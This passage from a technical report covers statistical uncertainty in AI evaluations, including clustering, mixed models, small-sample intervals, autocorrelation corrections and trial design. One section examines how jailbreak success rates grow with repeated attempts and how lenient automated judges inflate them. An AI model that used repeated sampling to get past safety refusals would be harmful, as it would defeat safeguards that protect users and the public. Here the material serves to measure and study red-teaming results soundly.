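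The direct method's predictions were too low because it treated a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. Feng and colleagues' model estimates how many such requests there are, but it does not cover testers who adapt.

The standard error of an at-least-once rate is simpler, because each prompt contributes one yes-or-no result. With 100 independently chosen prompts and a rate of 45%, it is 5 percentage points, even if attempts on the same prompt depend on each other. Making more attempts per prompt changes the quantity being estimated and is not a substitute for testing more prompts.

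### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method had 392 attempts per prompt and the second had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison did not show which method was better.

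Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models 49 times under each of many settings. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Some prompts that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to succeed. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but over 49 attempts many of the small chances produced a success.

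The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack method ranks higher. Feng and colleagues found that one method was less successful than another with one attempt but more successful with 15. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 50 requests. One led by 32 points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

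Nguyen and colleagues also tested the requests without any attack. With one answer per request, the success rate on Llama 2 was 0% by all three automated judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The judge that gave 100% checked only for refusal words and counted some incoherent answers as successes. For one attack method, the average success rate across three models was 96.0% by this judge and 2.7% by the judge that was strictest for that method.

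Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and does so independently each time, about 63% of prompts that always get harmless answers will have at least one false success in 100 attempts. Judges can also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. As with a faulty prompt template, making more attempts does not reduce this bias.

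CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. Weights & Biases reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate in its experiments from 57% to 80%. Developers do not yet report such results consistently. In VentureBeat's comparison of 2026 safety documents, Anthropic gave results for several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no results for this kind of attack.

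## Whether to test first or always allow for dependence

An evaluator can test results for dependence and correct the standard error only if the test finds some, or allow for dependence from the start. In September 2026, Schessl searched three collections of papers for evaluations of multi-turn conversations and found 443 candidate records. A program scanned the full text of 256 of them and flagged 208 for pooled turn-level tests, which treat every turn of every conversation as a separate observation. Among these, Schessl found only two studies by other researchers that handled the dependence statistically. One clustered its standard errors by conversation, and the other averaged the results within each agent's sequence of actions before testing.

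Schessl warns that these counts do not show how common either practice is. The program flagged a paper whenever words about turns appeared within 300 characters of statistical terms, and nobody checked most of the flags by hand. A paper could also have described its correction in words that the search missed. Schessl also examined 30 other entries more closely, chosen for convenience, and those results are easier to interpret. Twenty reported no turn-level tests. Of the other ten, five ignored the dependence, four dealt with it partly, and one averaged each person's results before testing. The largest uncorrected test pooled 15,345 responses.

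### What official guidance and software offer

Official guidance recommends error bars but covers the assumptions behind them in less detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the January 2026 release of AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft counts two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of items, and warns that prompt format and conditions in the task environment can add variation that the analysis leaves out. Many trials share such conditions, which can make the trials dependent.

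In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published joint guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends standard errors or intervals, several trials per item and full logs. It also notes that batching by the provider can change a model's answers even at temperature 0. But it treats the interpretation of results as out of scope and gives no test for dependence.

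Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes some corrections easy. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the usual standard error, a clustered version, a bootstrap and several kinds of interval, but no autocorrelation plot or runs test. If an evaluator runs each item several times, Inspect by default averages each item's trials before calculating the standard error, so ten trials on each of 500 items are not counted as 5,000 independent results.

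Standard errors are clustered only if the evaluator names a variable to cluster by. UK Government BEIS's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who contribute evaluations to an Inspect library, sets accuracy and its standard error as the minimum for pass-or-fail scores. An evaluator who does only this gets a standard error from the usual unclustered formula, whatever the benchmark's structure.

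Evaluators also need to be careful with the clustering example in Inspect's documentation, which clusters the science benchmark GPQA by a variable called "category". If the categories were physics, chemistry and biology, there would be only three clusters, and a 95% interval would need to extend 4.30 standard errors on either side of the estimate. By Abadie and colleagues' argument, the evaluator should not cluster by subject if the score describes only those three sciences.

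### Checking, clustering or modelling

NIST's advice to check randomness first suits laboratory instruments. Their readings arrive in time order, without labels showing which belong together, so their order is the main evidence of dependence.

Miller starts from what the evaluator already knows about the benchmark. If its authors wrote several questions about each passage, the evaluator should cluster by passage without testing whether the results are correlated. If they are not, the clustered standard error stays close to the usual one anyway. The same rule covers comparisons of two systems. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the difference between their scores on item $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar d$ the average difference. Then

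$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

To compute a clustered standard error, the evaluator adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. This accounts well for dependence among questions that share a passage or template. But it treats different clusters as independent, so it does not account for the dependence created when a server fault spoils questions about twenty neighbouring passages.

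Keller and colleagues describe the structure in an explicit statistical model. A mixed model for several systems that answer the same items has, in its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that system $j$ passes item $i$, $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. All trials on an item share the same $b_i$, which accounts for the correlation between them. An evaluator can add further terms for passages, days or servers.

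Keller and colleagues tested this approach with 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The approach also separated variation between items from variation between answers to the same item. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and judging logical arguments. Their answers to the same item were more consistent on the table task, but pass rates varied more between items. Running more trials per item would therefore improve precision more for the logic score, while adding items would improve it more for the table score.

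The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as that $b_i$ is normally distributed, though evaluators can check some of these against the data. Researchers have since used such models on larger and less regular datasets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt its own term because the same prompts recurred under several conditions. UK AISI's *HiBayES* argues generally for Bayesian versions, on the grounds that conventional methods often handle nested data and small samples poorly.

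A mixed model allows only for the groups the evaluator includes in it. In the example of 1,000 attempts spread over four days, a model without a term for the day would give a standard error as misleading as the usual formula's. Adding the term would help, but the model would still have only four days from which to estimate how much results vary from day to day.

Miller's approach is the safest of these for benchmark items with known passages or templates, because it does not rely on detecting the correlation in the data. It does not help with repeated trials of one task, where the order in which the results arrived may be the only information available.

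### Intervals for small benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues object to the interval normally built from either the usual or the clustered standard error. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, which assumes that the average is approximately normal and that the standard error is well estimated. In simulations with 100 independent items and true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the items with a bootstrap did not solve the problem.

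The failure is easiest to see when a system passes all 20 items of a small benchmark. The usual standard error is then zero, and so is the clustered one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for independent pass-or-fail results is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

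For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on the pass rate is nearly the same.

Neither of these simple intervals allows for dependence. Inspect has an option that replaces $n$ in the Wilson formula with an effective sample size. With a pass rate of 80% on 164 results, the interval runs from about 73% to 85% if the results are independent. With a design effect of 1.5, the effective sample size is 109 and the interval widens to between 71% and 86%.

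This remedy needs a clustered standard error above zero, so it doesn't work for the 20 straight passes. The evaluator could instead assume a correlation. If the 20 items come from five passages of four items each, and similar benchmarks suggest an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the lower limit of the Wilson interval drops from 84% to 73%. The alternative is to use the Bayesian model of clusters that performed best in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations.

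Miller disagrees little with Bowyer and colleagues about large benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for thousands of items, and Miller's argument also relies on a large number of questions. Their disagreement matters most for specialised benchmarks with a few dozen expensive tasks, where a test for dependence also has little power.

### Corrections for an ordered series

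When results come in sequence and no labels identify the clusters, the evaluator has to estimate the dependence from the series. The methods below are all meant to measure the covariance between nearby results without adding too much noise from distant ones.

**Newey-West standard errors** give less weight to longer lags. With $c_k$ as the estimated covariance at lag $k$,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[c_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)c_k\right].$$

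The evaluator chooses the longest lag $L$, multiplies each covariance up to that lag by its weight and adds the results. The weights ensure that the total is never negative. A common rule sets $L$ to three quarters of the cube root of $n$, rounded down, which gives four lags for 164 results and two for 30.

The method misses dependence that lasts much longer than $L$. In a short series it also underestimates the covariances it includes. For 30 results whose autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag 1 and decays geometrically, the two-lag version's estimate is on average only about half the true variance.

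**Averages of consecutive batches** give a standard error without estimates of autocorrelations. The evaluator splits the series into $b$ equal batches, averages each, and divides the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt b$. The 95% interval uses a $t$ distribution with $b-1$ degrees of freedom. This works if each batch is much longer than the span over which results depend on each other, so that the batch averages are almost independent. Thirty results are too few for batches that are both long and numerous. In the same example, five batches of six recover about three quarters of the variance, and the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side.

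**The block bootstrap** builds artificial series from pieces of the real one. The evaluator chooses a block length $m$, draws blocks of $m$ neighbouring results at random with replacement, and joins them until the new series has $n$ results. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and uses the standard deviation of the series' averages as the standard error. Blocks of length $m$ preserve a share $1-k/m$ of the pairs at lag $k$, and the joins break the rest. In a long series, the standard error is therefore close to the Newey-West one with $L=m-1$. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics other than averages. A short series has few different blocks to draw, and results near its ends appear in fewer of them.

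If the data contain natural units, the evaluator can resample them whole, as Schessl did with conversations, so that no join cuts through a unit. The number of repetitions can also matter. Schessl used 2,000, so the smallest p-value the procedure could give was 0.001. A single real finding among 113 tests would have needed a p-value below 0.00044 to pass the adjustment for multiple tests, so the procedure could not have reported one on its own.

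**Zhang's method** returns to the variance formula for correlated results. Zhang puts in the estimated autocorrelations up to a cut-off lag $c$, beyond which they no longer differ significantly from zero:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{s^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{c}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)r_k\right].$$

The cut-off makes the method depend on a significance test. If no autocorrelation in a short series is significant, the sum has no terms and the method gives the usual standard error, even when the true dependence is strong.

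Applying these methods to the earlier series of 20 trials, PPPP FFF PPP FFFF PPP FFF, shows how much the choices matter:

| Method | Choice | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pass-or-fail formula | none | 11.2 |
| Newey-West | 1 lag | 13.5 |
| Newey-West | 4 lags | 10.5 |
| Batch averages | 5 batches of 4 | 13.7 |
| Batch averages | 2 batches of 10 | 20.0 |
| Block bootstrap | blocks of 2 | 13.6 |
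| Block bootstrap | blocks of 5 | 7.9 |
| Zhang's method | cut-off at lag 1 | 15.6 |
| Zhang's method | cut-off at lag 3 | 8.7 |

The last rows use two different cut-offs because lags 1 and 3 are significant under the widening band but lag 2 is not. An evaluator could reasonably stop before the first insignificant lag or after the last significant one. The standard errors range from 7.9 to 20.0 points, and 20 trials cannot show which is closest to the truth.

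None of these methods works when the pass rate keeps wandering. Zhang (2010), in *Allan Variance and the Uncertainty of the Autocorrelated Measurements*, says the ordinary variance is unsuitable for non-stationary data such as a random walk. The Allan variance, which engineers use to describe the stability of clocks, is half the average squared difference between successive batch averages. For the daily pass rates in the four-day example, the square root of the Allan variance is 9.2 points, whereas independent trials at a constant pass rate would give about 3.2. If the Allan variance stays level or rises as batches get longer, running more trials in the same way won't make the average much more precise.

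### Choosing the formula after a test

A preliminary test changes the statistical properties of the analysis that follows it. In 1944, T. A. Bancroft calculated the bias that arises when a significance test decides which of two estimates a researcher uses. The problem also arises in comparing two averages, where researchers used to test whether the groups had equal variances and then choose a version of the $t$-test accordingly. Donald Zimmerman's simulations, published in 2004, showed that this did not keep the error rate at its intended level. He advised using the version that allows for unequal variances whenever the groups differ in size, without testing first.

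The same reasoning applies to autocorrelation. Suppose that an evaluator uses the usual formula when the lag-1 bar is inside the constant band and corrects the standard error when it is outside. If the test detects dependence with probability $\pi$, the share of intervals that contain the true value is roughly

$$\pi\times(\text{coverage after correction})+(1-\pi)\times(\text{coverage of the usual interval}).$$

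This treats the result of the test as unrelated to the error in the average, which is only approximately true for pass-or-fail data.

Take 164 results with a pass rate of 80% and an autocorrelation of 0.2 that decays geometrically. The constant band is ±0.153, and the lag-1 bar falls outside it about seven times in ten. In the other three cases the evaluator reports an uncorrected "95%" interval, which contains the true value about 89% of the time. Even a perfect correction in the detected cases would bring the overall figure only to

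$$0.7\times95\%+0.3\times89\%=93\%.$$

A real correction is imperfect, so the fairer comparison is with a Newey-West standard error that the evaluator uses every time. Normal approximations give the following coverage for 164 results:

| Procedure | Independent results | Autocorrelation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula every time | 95% | 89% |
| Newey-West with four lags every time | 94% | 93% |
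| Newey-West only after a significant bar | 95% | 92% |

Always correcting for dependence lowers coverage by about one percentage point when the results are independent and raises it by about four when they are not. Testing first does nearly as well on average. The objection is therefore correct but has modest consequences at this length, and either procedure is much better than ignoring dependence. An evaluator who still prefers to test first can raise the significance level from 5% to 20%, which lets the test detect this dependence between 80% and 90% of the time.

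Both approaches lose coverage when the series is short. With 30 results and an autocorrelation of 0.4, the constant band detects the dependence only about 40% of the time, and the usual 95% interval has about 80% coverage. Even if every detection led to a perfect correction, overall coverage would be about 86%. If the 30 results are independent, always correcting with a two-lag Newey-West interval reduces coverage from 95% to about 92%, because its variance estimate is noisy and tends to be too low. An evaluator with 30 results should rely on known clusters or a better design, since no formula makes up for the shortage of data.

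Schessl's checklist recommends that researchers both report the autocorrelations and the share of variation that lies between conversations, and use a method that allows for clustering whatever those numbers are. Reporting the autocorrelations does not make the interval less reliable, because the choice of method does not depend on them.

### Faults that a wider interval cannot repair

The best argument for still plotting the results is that dependence can be a sign of a fault. Correcting the standard error counts a burst of failures as part of the system's natural variation, although the evaluator may want to remove the burst.

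For example, a system that passes 80% of trials might make 500 attempts, 50 of which fail in a row because the provider's service times out. The expected score falls to 72%. The lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.28, far outside the constant band of ±0.088. A Newey-West correction with five lags raises the standard error from 2.0 to about 3.1 points, giving a 95% interval of about 66% to 78%, which still excludes 80%. If the evaluator wants to measure the model and not the reliability of the service, rerunning the 50 timed-out trials would remove the bias.

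An autocorrelation plot shows that neighbouring results resemble each other, but not where in the series the problem began. To find that point, the evaluator needs the pass rate in successive batches or a list of results in time order. If the log already labels timeouts as errors, counting them is simpler than either. The autocorrelation plot is more useful for faults that produce no error message, such as a memory shortage that makes an agent give up early.

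This use of the plot does not require a strict significance test. A bar just inside the band can be a good reason to read some transcripts, and a bar outside it may be harmless. But the evaluator should use evidence about the fault, such as timestamps and error codes, to decide which trials to exclude, and should rerun every trial in the affected period. Rerunning only the failures would raise the score by giving the system a second chance at tasks it had legitimately failed.

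### Designing the evaluation to limit dependence

An evaluator who has not yet run the trials can prevent some of these problems. Starting each trial in a clean environment removes one source of dependence, and choosing the order and timing of the trials carefully can limit the effects of other sources.

Randomizing the item order before the run separates item difficulty from changes over time. If a benchmark file goes from easy to hard and the system runs the items in that order, a falling pass rate could mean harder items or a failing server. In a random order, a failing server could still cause a lasting decline, but item difficulty could do so only by chance. The evaluator should record the file order, the run order, and the labels used to compute the clustered standard error.

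Interleaving helps most when comparing two systems. Suppose conditions worsen steadily during 1,000 trials, so that any system's pass rate would fall by four percentage points from start to finish. If system A makes the first 500 attempts and system B the last 500, the trend alone gives A a two-point advantage. If they alternate, the advantage shrinks to 0.004 points. Repeating the order ABBA throughout removes the effect of a steady trend completely, because A and B then have the same average position.

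The evaluator can go further by randomizing the order within each pair, tossing a coin for each item to decide which system runs first. If the two systems are equally good on every item and one trial does not affect the next, the labels A and B within any pair were just as likely to have been swapped. The evaluator can therefore compare the observed difference with the differences from thousands of random swaps. Because the randomness comes from the coin tosses rather than the server, this test remains valid under drift and slow fluctuations that affect both systems, and it needs no estimate of autocorrelation.

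Spreading the same number of trials over more days makes a long-run average more precise. In the four-day example, running 50 trials on each of 20 days instead of 250 on each of four would reduce the design effect from 5.9 to 1.96 and the standard error from 3.83 to 2.2 points. The evaluator would also have 20 daily averages to estimate the standard error from, so a 95% interval would extend 2.09 standard errors to either side instead of 3.18. If possible, each day should have a random selection of items, or every item once, so that differences between days do not reflect different tasks.

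The International Network asks evaluators to retain complete logs with the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, and its definition of metadata includes timestamps. To allow later checks for dependence, the evaluator should also record each trial's end time, number of retries and batch job identifier, along with its machine, account and start time. Providers do not normally reveal which requests their servers processed together, but start times and response times can suggest when load was high.
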